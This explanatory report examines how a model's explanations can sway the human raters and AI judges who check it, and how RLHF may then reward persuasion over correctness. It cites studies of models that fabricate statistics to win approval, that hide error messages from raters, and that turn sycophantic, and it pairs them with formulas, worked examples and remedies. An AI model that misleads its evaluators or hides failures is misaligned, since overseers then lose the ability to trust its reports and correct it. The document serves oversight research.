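# How a model's explanations influence the human and AI evaluations used to check it

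## How can a model's explanation influence the check on its own answer?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on judgments of the models' answers to train the models and decide which to release. People make many of these judgments, and other AI systems increasingly make them too. The judge often sees the model's explanation alongside its answer. The explanation may help the judge find a mistake, but it may also lead the judge to accept one. If that approval then shapes the next model, the check on the model can weaken.

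*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a rating task in which a model's explanation could influence the check on its answer. Each rater had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct, using a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model's choice of answer and its argument for that choice. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used stories from the same collection and put the ordinary reading time at 15 to 30 minutes. In three minutes, a rater can search the passage for a phrase or two but has to rely on the model's argument for most of the content.

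One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals. The model chose the wrong answer, that publishers' funds would increase, and supported it with what looked like quotations from economic studies, full of dollar figures. Wen and colleagues report that the model fabricated these statistics. The rater agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

### How verdicts become training

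Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such verdicts to change a model. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

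Training uses a reward model because asking a person to judge every answer would cost too much. Lambert calls the model's score a proxy at best and warns of over-optimization, where the score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. Wen and colleagues distinguish three things that are easy to confuse: whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time thinks it is correct, and what score it receives in training. If rhetoric misleads the raters, a reward model that imitates them may score rhetoric highly, and training will then favour it.

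RLHF is now only one part of post-training. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers also reward results that a program can verify. When the reward depends only on the verified result, a persuasive explanation does not increase it.

An AI judge is a language model that assesses another model's output, usually against written criteria such as correctness or relevance (*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, 2026). Its verdict can be a score, a label, a ranking or a preference between two answers, and *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also includes a written rationale as a possible output. Developers use AI judges in both training and testing. "Evaluator" covers raters, AI judges and reward models.

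Scalable oversight aims to keep supervision reliable when models work on tasks that people cannot easily judge alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the name "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can also mean rating a very large number of outputs. Most methods give the rater AI help. Bowman and colleagues let people question an unreliable chatbot while answering hard exam questions, or questions about long stories under a five-minute limit. People with the chatbot beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. So reading what a model writes can improve a person's judgment a good deal, even when the model is often wrong.

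### Approval rates and overreliance

The true approval rate is the share of correct answers that an evaluator accepts, and the false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts (Wen and colleagues call it the false positive rate). Researchers need both rates to judge an evaluator, because one that accepts everything has a perfect true approval rate but is useless as a check. To compute either rate, they need a gold label for each answer, which is a verdict from a more reliable method that they treat as the truth.

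In one experiment, short justifications made AI judges more likely to accept both wrong and correct answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and varied only the explanation attached. Without an explanation, the judges accepted on average 57.6% of the wrong answers and 76.7% of the correct ones. With a short justification attached to the same answers, they accepted 70.3% of the wrong ones and 87.4% of the correct ones. These acceptance rates are 100% minus the rejection rates reported in the paper.

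Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output or advice when the evaluator would have done better without it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. A person may accept an answer to save time without trusting it much. The opposite failure, underreliance, is rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore treats appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

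A high false approval rate does not by itself prove overreliance on explanations. The judges in Cai and colleagues' test accepted more than half of the wrong answers without seeing an explanation. Showing them one raised that rate by 12.7 points, and only this increase comes from the explanation. Without a comparison group that sees no explanation, an experimenter cannot tell how many of the false approvals the explanation caused.

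### From reliance to a loop

For explanations to weaken the check on a model more and more over time, four things have to happen in sequence:

1. The model gives an answer with an explanation.
2. The explanation changes the evaluator's verdict.
3. The verdict trains the next model, or helps to select it.
4. The next model's explanations change verdicts more than the last one's did.

An explanation that only changes a verdict is a case of reliance. Reliance can do serious harm. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. But if the doctor's decision never reaches the developer, there is no feedback loop, which needs all four links. The model stays the same, and the next doctor faces the same risk.

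The claim that verdicts shift more with each successive model is the hardest to establish, and it does not follow from the others. Training on influenced verdicts might mostly make the model's answers more correct, if correct answers earn more approval than persuasive ones. Developers may also mix in rewards that explanations cannot affect. Wen and colleagues found that one round of training made wrong answers to questions about long passages more convincing, but this does not show what further rounds would do.

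Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the whole sequence is likely for AI agents, systems that carry out many steps and ask a person for approval along the way. After hours of approving such requests, a person grows tired and starts to accept any fluent rationale. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even harder. This can happen without anyone intending it, if the developer optimizes for approval rather than for correct actions that someone has properly examined. This is a position paper, and they describe the loop as a potential one. Their evidence concerns fatigue, loss of skill and overreliance in people who use automated systems; they do not measure a model over successive rounds of training.

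### Training and evaluation

Verdicts influenced by a model's explanations can affect a developer's work in two ways. In training, they change the model, either directly or through a reward model. In evaluation, the developer uses them to report how good the model is, and so to choose between candidate models or decide whether to release one. The problem is harder for the developer to notice in evaluation, because the score that should reveal it rises as it gets worse.

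Cai and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of how large the distortion can be. Their main test set held 180 answers, of which 84 (47%) were correct. The averages above imply that the judges approved about two thirds of the set without explanations and 78% with short justifications. A developer who read approval as a measure of quality would record a gain of nearly 12 percentage points, even though the answers were the same.

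Wen and colleagues point out that companies evaluate, train and advertise their models using crowdsourced ratings, often from anonymous users who spend about a minute on a comparison. When the same kind of rating is used for both training and evaluation, a model that has learned to win raters' approval also scores well on the test of whether it improved. They add that spot checks by developers may not help, because the same arguments can persuade developers too.

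Something similar happened with an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the model with a small number of users and judged the result partly by the same kind of ratings. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the trial users liked it. The model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI does not attribute any of this to the model's explanations, so the case is not evidence about their influence. It does show that OpenAI used user approval both to train a major product and to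 decide whether to release it, and gave that approval more weight than the testers' concerns.

### Whose explanation, and of what kind

A self-explanation comes from the model being judged. It may be a chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, or a justification it writes afterwards. An assistant explanation comes from a second AI system that helps the evaluator. The distinction matters because training on the evaluator's verdicts rewards the judged model for anything that made them more favorable, including its own explanations. An assistant gets no such reward unless its developers also train it on whether raters end up agreeing with it. The assistant can also contradict the model, but this is less of an advantage if it tends to make the same mistakes, as a closely related model may well do.

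Either system can argue for a conclusion or quote evidence from a source, which the evaluator can look up and weigh. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking assistant that could show raters its reasoning, verdict and confidence, or only the search results and quotations it had found. Raters relied too much on the fuller version, and their trust was more appropriate when they saw only the evidence.

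Even accurate quotations can mislead. Wen and colleagues found models that picked fragments of the passage to support a wrong answer. A rater who checks each fragment against the text may still miss the error, because the sentence that refutes the answer may be elsewhere in the passage.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call an explanation plausible if it appears convincing or matches how people reason, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. An explanation can have one quality without the other. Suppose a user uploads a long contract, asks whether the notice period is 30 or 60 days, and mentions that it is probably 30. The model answers "30 days" because of that remark; without it, the model would have answered "60". Its explanation is unfaithful because it omits the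 remark and instead cites clause 14, which does set a period of 30 days, but for late payments. The explanation is still plausible to a hurried reader, who finds the number in the clause and accepts the wrong answer.

An explanation can also be faithful to bad reasoning. If the model had written that it was following the user's guess, its answer would still have been wrong, but the reader would have known to open the contract. Faithfulness matters to an evaluator, and plausibility alone is a risk, because the evaluator directly sees only how convincing the text is. That also depends on the reader. In an example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, technical vocabulary convinces a layperson to accept a diagnosis, while a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning.

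Researchers have not agreed on another test for the evaluator to use. A common method is to remove the words that an explanation names as important and see whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider this unreliable for language models, because their answers may change between runs of the same prompt or after a change as small as a comma. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that the demand for explanations that users find friendly and convincing may make those explanations less faithful.

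### What an independent check requires

A check on a model's answer is independent to the extent that it relies on evidence the model did not select or write. For the long passages, the gold labels came from three to five people who read the full passage without a time limit. Wen and colleagues also evaluated programs, using an average of 34 tests per problem that people had written without a time limit. A check is less independent if it relies on a quotation the model chose, even an accurate one, or on a second opinion from an evaluator who has read only the model's argument.

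The same requirement applies when developers check the evaluators. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* describes human preferences as an important reference for validating AI judges. But if the people and the AI judge have all read the same persuasive explanation, they may agree only because it persuaded them all. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) considers systems that automatically revise their answers based on an AI judge's comments, and recommends verifying the revisions with an instrument outside the exchange between the judge and the model.

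An explanation can mislead judges even when they see it alongside independent evidence. The judges in Cai and colleagues' test had the image in every condition, but they still accepted more wrong answers when they also saw the justification. One remedy, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest, is for reviewers to record their own view before they see an agent's recommendation. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a working version of this for checking an AI judge. A person and the judge label each conversation separately, and another reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning only if the labels differ.

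## When does training on ratings reward persuasion rather than correctness?

Training on ratings rewards approval. How much approval a model earns depends on how often it is right and on how its answers come across to the evaluator. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, h the true approval rate and f the false approval rate. The evaluator then approves this share of all answers:

approval = ph + (1 − p)f

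Evaluators approve a fraction h of correct answers and a fraction f of incorrect ones. If h and f stay the same, each extra percentage point of correct answers raises approval by h − f percentage points, so h − f measures the incentive to be correct. A model can also gain approval without getting more answers right, by explaining its answers in a way that raises h, f or both. If f rises more than h, the new explanations increase approval and also weaken the incentive to be correct.

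### A worked example

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and can explain its answers in a plain or a persuasive style.

| | Plain style | Persuasive style |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| True approval rate (h) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False approval rate (f) | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Approval | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Incentive to be correct (h − f) | 0.50 | 0.35 |
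| Correct share of approved answers | 80% | 71% |

Switching to the persuasive style raises approval by 16 points. To get the same increase in the plain style, the model would have to raise its accuracy from 60% to 92%. After the switch, further gains in accuracy also raise approval 30% less than before.

Ratings reward persuasion more when the model is wrong more often, because false approvals then make up more of the total. With the same rates, the persuasive style adds 11.5 points of approval if the model is right 90% of the time, and 22 points if it is right 20% of the time.

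Under the formula, an explanation that helps the rater can also lower approval. Suppose a candid style, which points out the weak steps in an argument, raises h to 0.85 and lowers f to 0.20. Raters now judge both correct and wrong answers more accurately, but approval falls from 60% to 59% because the model loses more approval on its wrong answers than it gains on its correct ones. At 80% accuracy, the candid style would get more approval, 72% compared with 70%.

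### Sensitivity and criterion

A rater who approves more wrong answers may have become worse at telling right from wrong, or simply more lenient. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two with a measure of sensitivity (d′) and a measure of the criterion (c):

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and higher rates give positive values. A larger d′ means the evaluator is better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. A negative c means the evaluator leans towards saying "correct". Both formulas assume that the evaluator's impressions of correct answers and of wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width.

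In the worked example, d′ falls from 1.37 to 1.16, so raters become somewhat worse at telling the answers apart, and c falls from −0.16 to −0.70, so they become much more lenient. The change in leniency alone would have caused most of the drop in h − f. If c fell to −0.70 while d′ stayed at 1.37, h would be 0.92 and f would be 0.51. The difference would then fall to 0.41, and this decrease is about 60% of the whole drop.

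d′ can rise even when the incentive, h − f, falls. In Cai and colleagues' test, short justifications made AI judges accept more correct and incorrect answers, and h − f fell from 0.19 to 0.17. Yet d′ rose from 0.54 to 0.61, which on its own would look like a slight improvement, while c fell from −0.46 to −0.84. The d′ and c values are approximate because they are computed from approval rates averaged over 14 judges, but they suggest that the justifications mainly made the judges more lenient.

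### Errors that the model cannot influence

Statisticians know h − f as Youden's index, J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive its effect on GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to a question and favours those that score above the group's average. If w is the share of wrong answers (1 − p), it changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, wrong answers die out. When J is zero, training has no direction, and when J is negative, wrong answers take over. As long as J stays positive, evaluation errors only slow the process. By this formula, the persuasive style in the worked example would slow learning by about a fifth without reversing it.

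Experiments with artificial errors are consistent with this. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python tasks and flipped some of the verdicts at random. The model's accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for errors. The model's best average score on unit tests was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%, where J is zero. These scores come from a single random seed, so small differences between them mean little.

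The experimenters set the rates of random error, so nothing the model wrote could change them. A model that learns to explain itself more persuasively, however, raises f as it trains. Rad and colleagues note that both rates may drift as the model and the evaluator change together, in which case their formula gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

An average over all wrong answers can also hide the ones that succeed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory with real test suites that let some faulty programs pass. As predicted for a positive J, training did not amplify the faulty programs in any of three model families. But in two of the families, the share of faulty programs stayed flat instead of shrinking.

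*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) argues that when a model learns from many questions at once, a wrong answer accepted on many of them can become more common, while training suppresses one accepted on only a few. This does not depend on the average false approval rate. The analysis concerns automatic checks and rests on simplifying assumptions that real models violate. If the same logic holds for explanations, training would favour devices that work on almost any question, such as a confident tone or an invented statistic. The growth may also be temporary, because the acceptance rate a wrong answer needs to keep growing rises during training.

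### How far training shifts the style

Developers usually restrain training so that the model does not move too far from where it started. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the standard method, which subtracts from each reward a penalty of β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of the output. The average of that logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved from the old one. Training that maximized this objective perfectly would give each output y the probability

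P′(y) = P(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where P(y) is the original probability, r(y) the reward, and Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β means weaker restraint.

Suppose the model in the worked example initially uses the persuasive style 10% of the time, and β is 0.05. The persuasive style gets 0.16 more reward, so training multiplies its odds by exp(0.16/0.05), or about 24.5. Its share rises from 10% to about 73%, which raises the overall false approval rate from 32.5% to about 48%. Approval rises from 62% to 72%, although accuracy stays at 60%. If β were 0.5, the persuasive style's share would rise to only 13%.

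This calculation gives the model one mix of styles for all questions. A model that could vary its style by question would do more harm. The persuasive style gets 0.10 more approval on questions the model answers correctly, where its share would rise to 45%, and 0.25 more on questions the model gets wrong, where its share would rise to 94%. This can happen without the model detecting its errors, as long as it learns to vary its style with features of the question that correlate with them, such as an obscure topic.

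As β approaches zero, even a tiny advantage in reward leads the model to use only the highest-reward style. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes RLHF as a sudden shift of this kind, to persuasive sophistry that is optimal for the learned reward.

The example also holds accuracy fixed, which suits questions the model cannot answer correctly. When the model sometimes finds the correct answer, the same formula strongly favours it, because even a plainly explained correct answer gets more approval (0.80) than a persuasively explained wrong one (0.55). Training on ratings therefore rewards persuasion rather than correctness mainly on questions that are hard for the model to answer correctly.

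### Raters who see only part of what happened

An evaluator may misjudge an answer because they can't see all the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what a system did, such as a log of its commands. These raters form a belief about what probably happened and tend to prefer whichever record looks better given that belief. Training then maximizes the system's apparent value rather than the true value the developer wants.

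For any course of events, the overestimation error is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Either error is zero when the difference goes the other way. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures of a trained system relative to a reference system:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the system more, and its apparent value is higher.
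- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the system less, but its true value is lower.

Their theorem compares the system with the best true value to the system with the best apparent value. If neither is best on both measures, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The second system has higher apparent value and lower true value than the first, so its difference is larger, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

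The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that raters choose noisily but sensibly given their beliefs, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons and treats the raters as if they saw everything. Lang and colleagues consider the assumption about raters' choices optimistic, since real people are less consistent.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can suppress its error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation works 60% of the time. A success is worth 1, a visible failure −1, and a hidden failure −1.2 because the user does not know to fix it. Skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried, so the rater values an empty log at −0.3. An agent that shows its errors has a true and an apparent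 value of 0.20. An agent that hides them has a true value of only 0.12 but an apparent value of 0.48, so training favours hiding. Training would stop favouring it only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 83% when the log is empty.

Overjustification comes from raters who are suspicious rather than trusting. When a successful installation leaves no message, a suspicious rater may assume that the agent skipped it, so the agent gets a better rating by printing a long log, even though the rater would rather not read it. A model that pads a correct answer with unnecessary reasons would be doing something similar.

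In the worked example, a correct answer is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, so overestimation is the same as false approval. The plain style produces 12 false approvals and 12 false rejections per 100 answers, so the approval rate happens to equal accuracy. The persuasive style produces 22 false approvals and 6 false rejections, so the approval rate exceeds accuracy by 16 points. Switching from the plain style to the persuasive one is deceptive inflation by Lang and colleagues' definition, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive.

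The theorem does not fully cover explanations. Lang and colleagues assume that the agent affects what the rater sees only through what happens in the environment, and they exclude systems that tell people how things turned out. Their example is an AI that manages someone's assets and assures them that the value is rising when it is not. A model's explanation of its own work is more like that assurance than like a log of what happened.

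A developer who knew exactly what raters would believe could in principle correct the training for it, but nobody knows real raters' beliefs that precisely. Lang and colleagues tested such a correction in four small simulations. Training with the correction found the best behaviour in three of them and ordinary training in none, though they attribute one of the successes to luck.

### How biased preferences tilt the reward

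Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a bias in raters' comparisons between answers reaches the trained model. They study sycophancy, meaning agreement with a false belief the user has expressed, but their first result holds for any trait of an answer. KL-regularized training makes a trait more common exactly when, among the original model's answers, those with the trait have a higher average value of exp(r/β), where r is the reward, than those without it. (Their β is the inverse of the β used here, so 0.05 here is 20 in their notation.) If training is weak, the trait becomes more common when answers with it have a higher average reward than answers without it.

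Strong training can make a model more sycophantic even when sycophantic answers have a lower average reward. Training weights answers exponentially by reward, so a few sycophantic answers with extreme scores can outweigh the lower average. The same could happen with a few exceptionally convincing wrong answers. The shift also depends on how much the original model's answers vary. If the model almost always corrects the user, training has very few agreeable answers to amplify.

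Training on ratings can reinforce an unwanted trait when it happens to appear alongside a good one. In an example from *Alignment Tampering* (2026), an AI judge picked an answer that had the unwanted bias but was also slightly less harmful than the alternative.

The bias in the reward comes from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Across these pairs, Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones when the average log-odds is positive, and a lower one when it is negative.

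Log-odds give strong preferences extra weight, so a few comparisons in which raters see the error clearly can outweigh many mild preferences for the wrong answer. Suppose raters compare an agreeing answer with ten different corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine of the corrections, and 1% of the time against the tenth, which exposes the error plainly. The average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are about −0.1, so the reward slightly favours correction.

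To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues turned factual questions into prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored both sets with publicly available reward models. The responses that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, but less common on the others, which were the majority.

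Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops the amplification, which is a penalty on the unwanted trait. In the worked example, the penalty on the persuasive style would be 0.16, equal to that style's advantage in approval. To apply the penalty, a developer would need a reliable detector for the trait, and training against an imperfect one may teach the model to show the trait in ways the detector misses.

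### Fixed reward models and fresh ratings

The KL formula and Shapira and colleagues' analysis both assume a fixed reward. In practice, developers may collect new ratings on the latest model's outputs and train a new reward model each round. Wolf and colleagues compared one round with four in a simulation where a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters and much smaller reward models were trained to imitate it. After the first round, the trained model's quality, as scored by the large reward model, collapsed once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, even though the small reward model still scored it highly. Fresh ratings prevented the collapse and narrowed the gap between the two scores, but gains levelled off after three rounds and a small gap remained.

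Training worked best when each round started again from the original model and used the pooled ratings from all rounds. Models that continued from the previous round did not recover well from early mistakes.

However, this experiment treated the simulated raters' scores as the truth, so the raters could not be misled. Fresh ratings brought the reward model closer to the raters, but they cannot correct the raters' own mistakes. If a new style of explanation misleads people, a fixed reward model that has never seen the style may score it badly, while a new one trained on fresh ratings will learn that people approve of it.

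In the worked example, if every round of training restarts from the original model, the persuasive style reaches 73% each time. If each round continues from the last, the style reaches 73% after the first round and 98.5% after the second, and the false approval rate levels off just below 55%. That rate can rise further only if new explanations make raters accept wrong answers even more often, or if raters become easier to persuade.

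A feedback loop that has stopped growing may still have produced a bad model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reviews work on performative prediction, the study of models that change the data on which developers later retrain them. Standard results show that retraining converges when the model affects the data only weakly. Further retraining then leaves the model unchanged, but another model might perform better. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes repeated RLHF as a game in which the model's outputs shape the training data of the next reward model. Ordinary RLHF ignores this influence and, in the paper's analysis, converges to a misaligned result.

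Raters' tastes can also change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model users who choose which outputs to train on and whose tastes shift with what they see. If developers train only on the chosen outputs, whichever kind of output had an early advantage eventually dominates. A style could therefore dominate just because raters saw it often and got used to it.

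### What stops the growth

If correct answers are easier to explain well, persuasion does not weaken the incentive to be correct and may even strengthen it. Suppose better explanations raised the approval rate for correct answers (h) from 0.80 to 0.95 and the rate for wrong answers (f) only from 0.30 to 0.35. Overall approval would rise from 60% to 71%, and h − f would rise from 0.50 to 0.60. Correct answers may have this advantage because they usually have real evidence behind them, while wrong ones need a selective or invented case. But a model can learn to invent evidence. In the simulated trials in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), rewarding a model only for changing a juror's belief raised its fabricated claims from about one to more than six per trial.

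Raters can remove the advantage of invented evidence by checking some of it and rejecting any answer in which they find a fabrication. If a rater has a 10% chance of checking each claim, an explanation with six fabricated claims escapes detection 53% of the time. If fabrications like these supported every persuasive wrong answer in the worked example, the false approval rate would drop from 0.55 to 0.29, slightly below that of the plain style. Correct answers with real evidence would keep their true approval rate of 0.90. The persuasive style would still earn more approval overall, but only because raters would approve more correct answers.

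A heavier penalty for the errors that raters already notice works less well. Suppose the model now loses a full point when raters reject a wrong answer. This gives it more reason to be correct in either style, but also more reason to hide its errors, because raters spot 70% of the wrong answers in the plain style and only 45% in the persuasive one. The persuasive style's advantage therefore grows from 0.16 to 0.26.

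Later contact with the truth avoids this problem, because it catches the errors that raters approved. Suppose a developer compares a share a of approved answers with gold labels and deducts k points for each one that proves wrong. The expected reward is then

ph + (1 − p)f(1 − ak)

When ak equals 1, wrong answers receive no reward on average, however persuasive they are. A developer who checks one approved answer in five would need to deduct five times the approval reward for each wrong answer found. The persuasive style would still lead by 6 points, all from correct answers that raters would otherwise have rejected. Using an answer may also reveal whether it was correct, as when a program fails, and hindsight feedback (ratings given once the consequences are known) can bring that information into training.

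Theoretical results support adding outside evidence in every round of training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated training on outputs selected by a reward model maximizes the expected reward, and its experiments show that this process amplifies the reward model's biases. It also proves stability results for training that includes some real data at each step. In Wei, Xie and colleagues' model, with a large enough share of reference data, the system reaches the same outcome from any starting point, so an early advantage no longer decides the result. For ratings, the nearest equivalent would be a steady supply of gold labels from people who have not relied on the model's explanations.

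## Do people catch fewer errors when a model explains its answer?

The worked example assumed that persuasive explanations raise the false approval rate from 0.30 to 0.55. The size of this effect varies widely across experiments. In one experiment, people given an AI explanation accepted roughly twice as many wrong answers as people given the source text. In another, where everyone could open the evidence, explanations made no clear difference.

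Most of these experiments studied people making a decision or checking a fact, rather than raters who label outputs for AI developers. Raters make a similar judgment, though, because they also see an answer, sometimes with reasons, and accept or reject it.

### Earlier experiments

Before chatbots became common, many researchers hoped that explanations would help a person and an AI system make better decisions together than either could alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that the studies reporting a benefit had used AI systems that were more accurate than the people they advised. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI raises their accuracy, and letting the AI decide alone would raise accuracy further.

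Bansal and colleagues ran user studies on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone on every task. But they found no benefit from explanations compared with displaying the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the likely benefit. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, it gives them little reason to check. In the paper's experiments, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the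 AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared a language model's explanations with retrieved passages as aids for checking claims. People checked claims faster with the explanations than with the passages, and about as accurately overall. But they relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. Explanations that argued both for and against a claim reduced this overreliance but were not clearly better than the passages.

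### What an answer does without an explanation

An AI's answer can make people less willing to admit they don't know something, even when the answer comes with little or no explanation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult a language model, which the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong.

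In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined only 6%. Later experiments also measured accuracy. When no money was at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9.2%. Some people must therefore have given up correct answers they knew or could have worked out. In the one experiment that measured it, confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

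Financial incentives helped somewhat. When participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, people with the AI consulted it less often, and their accuracy rose from 7–11% to 14–17%, depending on the experiment. But they still declined to answer at most 8% of the questions, while people with the same incentives and no AI declined 21–41%. The results were similar when the AI's advice appeared automatically.

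The model in these experiments was almost always wrong, so they cannot show how people would treat advice that is usually right. They still matter for interpreting studies of explanations, because a comparison group that sees only the AI's answer may already rely on it too much.

### Chains of thought, justifications and two-sided explanations

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared showing people only a model's answer with also showing them one of several kinds of explanation. The problems came from the mathematics, physics and chemistry sections of an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates who could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers.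 Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, a justification that a different model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
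|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided justifications persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation improves their judgment. Their figures support only part of this. The one-sided justification raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but raised acceptance of correct answers by about 14. The full chain of thought left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. It helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided explanation did, though the two-sided explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most.

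The groups were also small. Each made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 points. Neither the 4-point rise with the one-sided justification nor the 7-point fall with the two-sided explanation is firm evidence of a real effect. The larger gains on correct answers are about twice their standard error.

Palod and colleagues measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3%, and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% in the other groups. They suggest that participants in the answer-only group knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet they also write that explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, which is one way the paper's conclusions contradict its figures.

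False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can fall even if people catch no more errors. When people saw the full chain of thought, it fell from 47.3% to 41.9% because they accepted more correct answers, but they accepted wrong ones as often as before.

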